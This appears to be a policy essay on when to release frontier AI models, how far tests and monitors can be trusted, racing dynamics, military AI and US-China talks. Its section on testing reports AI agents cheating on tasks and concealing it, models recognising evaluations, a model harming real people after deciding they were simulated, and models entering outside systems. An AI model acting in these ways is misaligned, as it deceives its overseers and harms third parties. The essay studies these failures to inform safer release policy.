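A larger decision, again with invented figures, shows how to weigh the two errors. A developer has finished a frontier model. Releasing it today carries a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $5 billion. Each month of testing, with repairs to whatever the tests turn up, halves that chance. Each month of delay also costs society $1 billion in benefits. If $p$ is the chance of the loss, $L$ its size and $b$ the monthly benefit, the expected cost of waiting $n$ months is

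$$C(n) = \frac{pL}{2^n} + bn$$

The developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, and it gives up $0.4 billion in profit for each month of delay.

| Months of testing | Expected loss ($bn) | Benefits lost ($bn) | Total for society ($bn) | Total for the developer ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1 | 3.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.25 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 3 | 3.63 | 1.26 |
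| 4 | 0.31 | 4 | 4.31 | 1.63 |

Society should wait two months. The second month of testing reduces the expected loss by $1.25 billion and costs $1 billion in delay, while a third would cost the same but reduce the loss by only $0.63 billion. The developer does best by releasing immediately, which leaves the world $1.75 billion worse off on average than waiting two months.

One remedy is to make the developer pay for more of the damage. If it bore a third of the loss, it would wait two months. If it bore all of the loss, it would wait three months, which is too long, because it ignores the $0.6 billion of each month's benefits that goes to other people. (Hardly any company could pay $500 billion anyway.) Liability can therefore lead a developer to release too early or too late, and it is hard to set at the right level without the same figures a regulator would need.

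The 1 percent starting risk is the least certain of those figures. Two months is the right wait if the starting risk is between 0.8 and 1.6 percent. At 0.1 percent the developer should release at once, and at 10 percent it should wait five months. So if testing halves the risk each month, people whose estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold need only disagree by five months about how long to wait. If a month of testing removed only a fifth of a 1 percent risk, the $1 billion it saved would only cover the $1 billion cost of the delay, and waiting would gain nothing.

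That would not make release safe. The calculation determines when to release a system, on the assumption that release is worthwhile at some point. If the model's lifetime benefits were $3 billion and testing could not bring the expected loss below $4 billion, nobody should release it. Where the harm is irreversible, the model's risk should also have to stay below an absolute limit.

### After release

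A developer can release a system in stages, starting with a few users or narrow powers and extending them as evidence comes in. A limited release can reveal rare faults that earlier tests missed. If one conversation in 10,000 brings out a dangerous fault, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of catching it, while a limited release with 50,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance. The bank might let its agent only recommend sales at first, then sell up to $1 million a day, then the full $50 million. The agent would move up a stage only after an agreed number of days without a serious error. But watching the agent in a calm market teaches the bank little about how it would act in a panic, so the replayed crises still matter.

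Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. The bank needs records of what the agent did, and a person or program that reads them in time to stop a sale. Developers typically use one AI agent to watch another, checking both its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This may soon work less well. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent, and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer who wants to release early and promises to watch closely should therefore have to show that its monitors catch planted misbehaviour in the model being released, rather than rely on results from the previous one.

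The last step is withdrawal. The developer and the bank should agree in advance what would trigger it, because after a bad week both will have reasons to explain the evidence away. They should also rehearse it. If the staff who used to manage the cash have left, the bank can't switch the agent off without causing the shortage it wanted to avoid. Withdrawal is impossible for an open-weight model, so its safety case has to be strong enough without this step.

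### How far tests can be trusted

All of this depends on tests that reveal how a system will behave in use. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on whether tests do this, mainly because AI agents cheat on them and often suspect that they are being tested.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

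Two of Google's other models had rates of 8.0 and 18.6 percent, so a developer's name is a poor substitute for testing each model. The rates are better for ranking models than for predicting how often one would cheat in a bank, because the work there differs from the 25 scenarios. They may still be a sign of wider misbehaviour. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August, which found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

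The same tracker shows how a low rate can mislead. When testers try to trick GPT-6.2 Astra into helping with biological weapons, they succeed in 2.9 percent of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. In practice they are not independent, and a company can ban an account long before the twenty-fourth try. But a safety case based on the rate per attempt still has to account for attackers who keep trying.

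Cheating also distorts how ability is measured. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, every model the institute checked tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time. The models did not reliably admit it afterwards, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more. A model that finds the answer online looks more capable than it is, so a regulator might hold it back as dangerous, or a bank might trust it with work it can't do. AISI reads transcripts by hand to prevent this, which takes time that a fast release schedule may not allow.

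The opposite error comes from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in a pre-release AISI test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It is difficult to hide a test from a model. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to disguise where it was, but the agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that models can't memorise them, but models may still recognise that they are test questions.

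The 96 percent figure does not show that suspecting a test changed the model's behavior. A model that suspects it is being tested even in real use might behave the same way there as in tests. Evaluators need to know whether the model behaves worse when it believes the situation is real, but they can't easily create that belief.

Suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and a safety test passes every safe model and catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 30 percent of them, that chance rises to 7.2 percent, even though the developer holds the same certificate.

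In a July 2026 incident at AISI, however, a model seems to have behaved worse because it believed nothing was real. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off safeguards to see the most the model could do. In October, AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm had resulted but called the incident serious.

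Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was acting against were part of the test. It also often went ahead in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly decides a person is simulated will do the same damage as one that disregards harm to people.

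XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of the test. The result supports release if training improved, but supports very little if the models merely recognised the test. Until evaluators can tell which explanation is right, a release rule should treat a failed test as strong evidence of danger and a passed one as weak evidence of safety, and rely more on limits that work whether or not the model recognises a test.

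### When many firms rely on one model

The bank in the example could do everything right and still contribute to a disaster. Suppose 20 banks each use a cash agent that has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. If they use unrelated models, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 730,000. If they all use the same model and failures come from a fault in it, the chance that all 20 fail together is 1 in 100. Each bank's own risk is still 1 percent, so 20 careful safety cases would look the same whether or not the banks shared a model.

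Markets can make a shared fault worse. If 20 copies of an AI agent detect the same warning sign, they sell the same bonds in the same hour. The price falls, and the agents treat the fall as another warning. An agent that passed every test alone could still behave this way, because none of the tests included 19 other copies trading in the same market.

Only an organization that can see across firms, usually a financial regulator, can deal with this. It could ask banks which model they depend on, test many agents together in a simulated market, and require each bank to keep a way of working without its agent. It could also make banks spread their use across several models, but given the cheating rates that Gray Swan found, it should not do this mechanically. Moving a bank from a model that cheats in 1 percent of runs to one that cheats in 50 percent would add variety but make cheating much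 more likely. Banks in different countries buy from the same few developers, so a national regulator sees only part of the dependence. Military use adds the danger that rival states' systems will react to one another.

### Use inside the company

A release rule that takes effect only when a model goes on sale would miss some of the most capable systems. In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

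Outsiders can't check most of this account, but Anthropic is right that a model can be dangerous before release, which matters for a release rule. A company's own staff may give a model more access than most customers would, including to the company's code, its computers and the training of its next model. Thieves may also steal the model. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, report that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies. They want developers to show that the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent that went rogue, and can be trusted.

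A rule triggered only by public release would also wrongly reward developers for keeping models internal. A developer whose model failed the test could still use it internally to build a better one, while a more open competitor waited for approval. The rule should therefore apply earlier, for instance when a model crosses a capability threshold or when staff first let it act on the company's systems without approving each step.

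A global response cannot simply demand full testing before any internal use, because testing is itself a use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, came to light only in August.

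Containment therefore has to be in place before the first dangerous test. AISI drew this conclusion after its own incident. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, and began to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of its work, but it could learn less about new models during the weeks of the pause.

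### The United States in 2026

In 2026, the US government made decisions about the release of AI models without a law governing release. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

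Licensing is acceptable in itself, since aircraft and medicines need approval too, but their manufacturers can read the standard in advance. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers that can't read the standard have to guess what evidence would satisfy it, and they can't show that officials have applied it wrongly or more harshly to one company than to another.

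There is a case for what the government did. Some of the abilities in question were new, legislation could have taken years, and publishing the details of a cybersecurity test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. These are reasons to keep test questions secret, but not to withhold what level of risk is too high, which official decides, how long a review can take or how to appeal. The European Union's AI Act at least puts developers' duties into published law.

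The 30-day period is also a poor fit because the right wait depends on the risk. In the invented example, a month of testing would leave half the danger in place, but a month would be too long for a model with a starting risk of 0.1 percent. A better rule would set a short review for every frontier model and extend it only when the evidence justified more time.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days and came after release, when customers may already have built the models into their work. If 20 banks had been running their cash agents on one of these models, all 20 would have needed their fallbacks at the same time. A government that intends to use withdrawal as a safeguard should therefore ask about fallbacks before it approves a model for such work.

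Secrecy also undermines the Venice scientists' proposal that states recognise one another's safety frameworks, which would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country. A foreign ministry cannot sensibly recognise a framework it has not read, so it must either test the models again or take the US government's word for them.

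## Reducing the risk of racing and military escalation

A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to skip the tests that a release rule requires, and its government has a reason to let it. This pressure was visible in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's work and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". President Trump told reporters the same month, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

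If Trump is right, the earlier calculation of how long to wait was incomplete, because each month of testing reduces the developer's chance of finishing first as well as losing a month's benefits. A state might be willing to test for two months if its rival did the same, but still skip testing because it can't see what the rival is doing.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability $s$.

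A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice, they all choose the same $s$. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\delta$ raises its chance of winning by about $\delta/\mu$, and winning in a rival's place is worth $es$ to it. But it would have won with probability $1/n$ anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by $\delta$. The gain $es\delta/\mu$ equals the loss $\delta/n$ when

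$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne}$$

or $s = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, so disaster follows half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams drops to 60 percent, and with two teams it disappears. A larger $\mu$ also helps, because skill then decides more of the race and cutting corners decides less.

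Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that giving teams information about capabilities raises the risk. If each of two fully hostile teams learns its own capability, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a stronger team that expects this cuts safety too. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level of only up to $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the next team and $e$ is the enmity between teams, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

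The formulas do contain exceptions. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

This finding concerns information about capability, so it doesn't necessarily count against transparency between states. A regime would mainly reveal how careful each side is being, which the teams in the model never learn before they choose. The model also has no agreements, penalties or second race. Its results support a regime that reduces hostility, is wary of close contests and has fewer teams, though merging teams would concentrate power.

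### When reassurance is enough

A simpler game, with invented payoffs, shows what an agreement between two states would have to do. Each state can be careful or rush. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, $x$ |
| A rushes | $x$, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff from rushing alone, $x$, determines what kind of agreement can work. If $x$ is 4, a state that rushes gets 4 instead of 3 when its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival rushes. Both states therefore rush and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

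Enforcement can help. If outsiders catch half of all violations, the penalty for rushing alone has to exceed 2 to bring its average payoff below 3. Retaliation can also work if the game continues. A state that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by always rushing. Cheating no longer raises the state's expected total payoff once each round has at least a one in three chance of leading to another. But if one side can win the race permanently, the loser has no later round in which to retaliate.

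If rushing alone yields only 2, a state does best to be careful when it expects the other to be careful, and to rush when it expects the other to rush. Care is the better choice whenever a state thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful. Fear rather than greed causes the race here, so reassurance can end it. If exchanging test results raised each side's confidence that the other will be careful from 40 to 60 percent, both would switch from rushing to being careful, even without a penalty. A penalty that lowers $x$, the payoff from rushing alone, from 4 to 2 puts the states in this same situation, so enforcement needs reassurance alongside it.

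If it is so dangerous for both states to rush that each gets −1, while a state that rushes alone still gets 4, each state wants the other to back down. Each then gains by looking committed to the race, so some talk of winning at any cost may be a bargaining tactic.

The evidence is mixed on which game the United States and China are playing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but have also declared how much AI matters for global competition. The slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that developers do not always see rushing as their best option, though both companies were near the front, where the race model predicts more room for caution. Trump's remark about winning points to a prisoner's dilemma.

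Whether reassurance is enough probably depends on the issue. Neither state gains if its own software starts a nuclear war by mistake, so reassurance could help a lot there. But a state could gain a great deal from being the only one with the best general-purpose model, so restraint on those models probably needs enforcement, which depends on verification.

### How immature military AI could start a war

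Premature deployment is more dangerous in an army than in a bank, because a rival reacts to the mistake. If one side's air defences pick targets in seconds, the other side has to respond as quickly, and commanders lose time they might have used to notice an error. A mild version of this happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, but nobody can pause a war between two states in that way.

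Systems also fail in conditions their designers did not foresee, and in war the enemy tries to create such conditions. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software was far simpler than a modern AI model, which can fail in many more ways.

Signals also become harder to interpret. When a piloted aircraft crosses a border and turns back, the other side can take the turn as a sign of restraint. A drone that does the same may be following an order, malfunctioning, or obeying someone who has hacked it. A government that guesses wrong may retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered.

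The most serious danger is to nuclear command, the people and equipment a state uses to decide on and order a nuclear strike. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false, partly because a real first strike would have used far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

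Suppose, again with invented figures, that a warning system gives one false alarm a year. An officer with ten minutes to think rejects 99.9 percent of false alarms, and an officer with two minutes rejects 99 percent. Over 30 years, the chance that someone acts on a false alarm is about 3 percent with ten minutes and 26 percent with two. An AI adviser that speeds up the decision could therefore do harm even if its advice were as good as a person's.

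AI could also threaten nuclear forces from outside. Software that finds hidden submarines or mobile launchers could make a state fear losing its weapons in a first strike, giving it a reason to fire them early in a crisis. An AI-assisted break-in to a command network might look like preparation for an attack even if the intruder only wanted information.

However, AI can also reduce the risk of escalation. With better sensors, Petrov's superiors could have learned sooner that no missiles were coming. Rules should therefore target uses that shorten the time for decisions or threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, rather than military AI in general.

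### Confidence-building measures

During the Cold War, the two blocs agreed on many small steps, called confidence-building measures, to make accidents and misreadings less likely without giving up weapons. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) laid out much of the agenda for applying such measures to AI. One of its models is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for ships and aircraft that met at close quarters. A similar agreement for autonomous systems could set rules for how drones behave near the other side's forces. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest exchanges about how militaries test their systems, visible markings for autonomous craft, areas where such craft are not allowed, and strict human control over nuclear launches.

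Such steps take little effort and reveal few secrets, so rivals can accept them before they trust one another. But they do nothing to stop a state that wants to attack, and they can fail in the kind of crisis they are meant for. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon requested a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

The most progress has been on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, summarised in *APEC live* (2026), Xi called more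 generally for AI to remain under human control.

Under this wording, someone who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is "involved", and neither side has defined a "major" operation. A commitment to have a named official decide, with enough time and with information that doesn't all come from one AI system, would do more to prevent a near miss like the one in 1983.

*APEC live* also reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised talks to reduce nuclear risk. Those talks would be a natural place to bring Russia, a third nuclear power, into the commitment on human control.

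### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*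 (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the week. On Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which meant states still disagreed on it. The draft at about two on Saturday morning still called for states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

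The result is a mandate for a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The mandate does oblige the experts to produce a text, but Russia and the United States can still veto binding rules in 2028, and armies will have two more years to deploy these weapons.

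Løvold thinks that states which want binding rules must now seek them outside the convention. States did this with the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect civilians in many countries, but it would not reduce tensions among the three militaries most likely to set off a nuclear crisis. Even a treaty that all three joined might not address the risk of escalation, because the Geneva talks are mostly about lawful targets and human responsibility, and a weapon can comply with all such rules and still alarm a rival into firing first.

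### The United States and China in 2026

The US and China, the two leading AI powers, made more progress with each other than they did in Geneva, though much of it is still only an outline. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The Americans kept chip export controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, out of the talks. China's commerce ministry called the AI part of that week's trade talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

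Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The two governments agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government expected it in November. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump meanwhile said he was reluctant to add guardrails.

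On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in a speech in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

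The differences showed within a week. On 16 November, the day Washington announced its new limits on access to AI chips, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered a question about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The spokesperson said that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

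Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. The visible results on AI were this support for minimum guardrails and the statement on military decisions.

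On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the separate round of dialogue as due that month. By early December, there was no public sign that officials had held it, though they may have met quietly or counted the talks in Shenzhen as that round. Trump and Xi have another chance to talk in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Public statements about the incident channel also do not specify who would staff it, which incidents qualify, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

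The intrusion by an OpenAI model into an Australian government portal shows why the threshold matters. The portal held health statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the portal had been Chinese, a threshold based on damage might not have required the US government to report anything, even though Chinese officials would have seen a break-in from an American company's computers. A threshold based on whose systems the AI entered would have triggered a warning. That threshold is better for preventing escalation because the victim has to decide how to react before anyone has measured the damage.

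Even the name of the technology causes difficulty. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Beijing uses "AI". If the American term covers only the most advanced models, the channel might not cover a collision between two drones, and handling it would depend on the military memorandum instead.

A state could also abuse a channel by attacking on purpose, then calling the attack a malfunction and asking for patience. The receiving government will therefore want some evidence with the message, such as logs or a record of when the developer shut the model down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The two governments could agree on the format of this information now and practise with harmless messages.

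### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists doubt that talks can stop a race and would rely on threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on model training and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Expecting this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states are already close to this situation, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want states to make the threat safer by agreeing on steps of escalation and by building data centres away from cities.

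This idea is attractive because it needs little trust. It also gives the leader a reason to accept inspection, since a rival that can see what a project is doing has less cause to attack it. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness, because nuclear retaliation follows an event that nobody can miss, while sabotage has to come before the dangerous event, based on a guess about what a rival's model will be able to do. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, are among those who doubt that such threats would produce stability.

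A state's decision to strike a rival can depend heavily on its guess about whether the rival is about to dominate. As an invented example, suppose the state would lose 100 if the rival dominated and 100 if a war started. A strike has a 50 percent chance of preventing domination and a 10 percent chance of starting a war. Its expected loss is then 10, and its expected benefit is 50 times the probability that the rival is about to dominate, so striking is worthwhile once the state puts that probability above 20 percent. An intelligence report that raised the estimate from 15 to 25 percent would lead the state to attack, and spies could easily be wrong by that much.

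Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, because the target keeps its researchers and their ideas. If progress comes to depend more on better algorithms than on huge data centres, rivals will have less to monitor or attack. The threat of sabotage is probably most useful as a background reason to negotiate. Relying on it as the main policy would make global stability depend on estimates that experts can't make well.

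### The case for racing to a lead

Others accept the race and want their own side to win it. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace the case for racing to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else), that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

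Supporters add that much safety research requires studying advanced models, so slowing AI down would also slow that research. They can also cite the race model, in which the leader's safety grows with its lead. A country a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still finish first. Bessent makes the related argument that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

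Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that even if the four assumptions hold, racing is a mistake, including for the likely winner. Racing raises the chance that AGI escapes human control, which would harm the winner along with everyone else. A rival that believes AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage also has a motive for preventive war. They later question the assumptions, arguing that the first to reach AGI may not gain total dominance and that other states may not be set on racing. Their main strategic point is that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In the two-state game, a government that announces that it will race makes the other state less confident that it will be careful. This can push the other state's confidence below 50 percent, the point at which being careful stops being worthwhile.

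The race model shows the same trade-off. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. If a sprint widens the lead to 0.4 but raises enmity to 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, and the risk rises to 60 percent. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader gains it without frightening its rivals too much and then uses it to improve safety.

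Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. Washington and Beijing cannot be that certain about each other while both keep agreeing to talk, and a working incident channel would give each better evidence of what the other is doing. A rival that talks and races at once is a harder case for critics of racing. Against such a rival, a state could keep its existing lead, protect its models from theft, and offer to slow down in steps that each side can check before taking the next.

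## Deciding which states must take part and what they receive

Even if the United States and China slowed down together, a third country could undo their agreement by not slowing down. How many other countries they would need depends on how states' efforts combine, which varies from rule to rule.

### Weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the extreme case in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). On a low-lying island, each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall. A flood comes in at the lowest stretch, so the least careful owner sets the level of safety for everyone, and the others gain nothing by building higher. If $q_i$ is the height that owner $i$ builds, the island's protection is

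$$Q = \min(q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n)$$

By contrast, a tonne of greenhouse gas emissions cut in one country counts as much as a tonne cut in another, so a few large emitters can make most of the needed cuts without the rest.

Smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because travellers could carry the disease back to countries that had eliminated it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, after a ten-year campaign that cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from foreign donors. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett explains that such problems can be easier than they look, because a state that expects all the others to finish the job usually has a reason to finish it too, as in the game where reassurance is enough to secure cooperation. States that lag tend to lack money or a working health service, so helping them works better than threatening them.

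Most AI risks fall somewhere between a sea wall, which protects only as well as its lowest section, and greenhouse gases, where one state's cuts help even if others make none. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten states each have a 1 percent chance a year of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 9.6 percent. If nine of the states cut their own risk to 0.1 percent, the total falls to 1.9 percent, a large reduction without the tenth state's help. But the tenth state now accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, and its share will grow if careless developers move there.

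A limit on training the most capable models concerns few states, since hardly any have companies that could train one. A rule against publishing dangerous model weights comes much closer to needing every state, because a model published in one country is available in all of them the same day. DNA screening also comes close to needing every state. One regime may therefore need a handful of states for one rule and nearly every state for another.

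### Finding the smallest sufficient group

A group of states is sufficient for a rule if the states outside it cannot defeat the rule while it has to hold. To find the smallest such group, negotiators can ask which states can build frontier models, which supply the chips and data centres, which host them, and which could catch up in time. They can then leave out any state the members can slow down without its consent.

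Here is an invented case, in which the leading developers are to train nothing more capable for 18 months.

| State | Role | Months behind the leader | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leading developer | 0 | Yes |
| B | Developer with its own chips | 6 | Yes |
| C | Makes machines that A's and F's chip suppliers need | – | Yes |
| D | Hosts data centres full of imported chips | – | Only if suppliers can't attach conditions to the chips |
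| E | Developer | 24 | No |
| F | Developer that depends on imported chips | 15 | No, if A and C can halve its pace |

Three states are enough if A and C can control what happens to the chips in D and can slow F down. F would then need 30 months to reach the level where A stopped. If the rule had to hold for 36 months, both E and F would reach that level within that period, so the members would have to bring them in or slow them down further.

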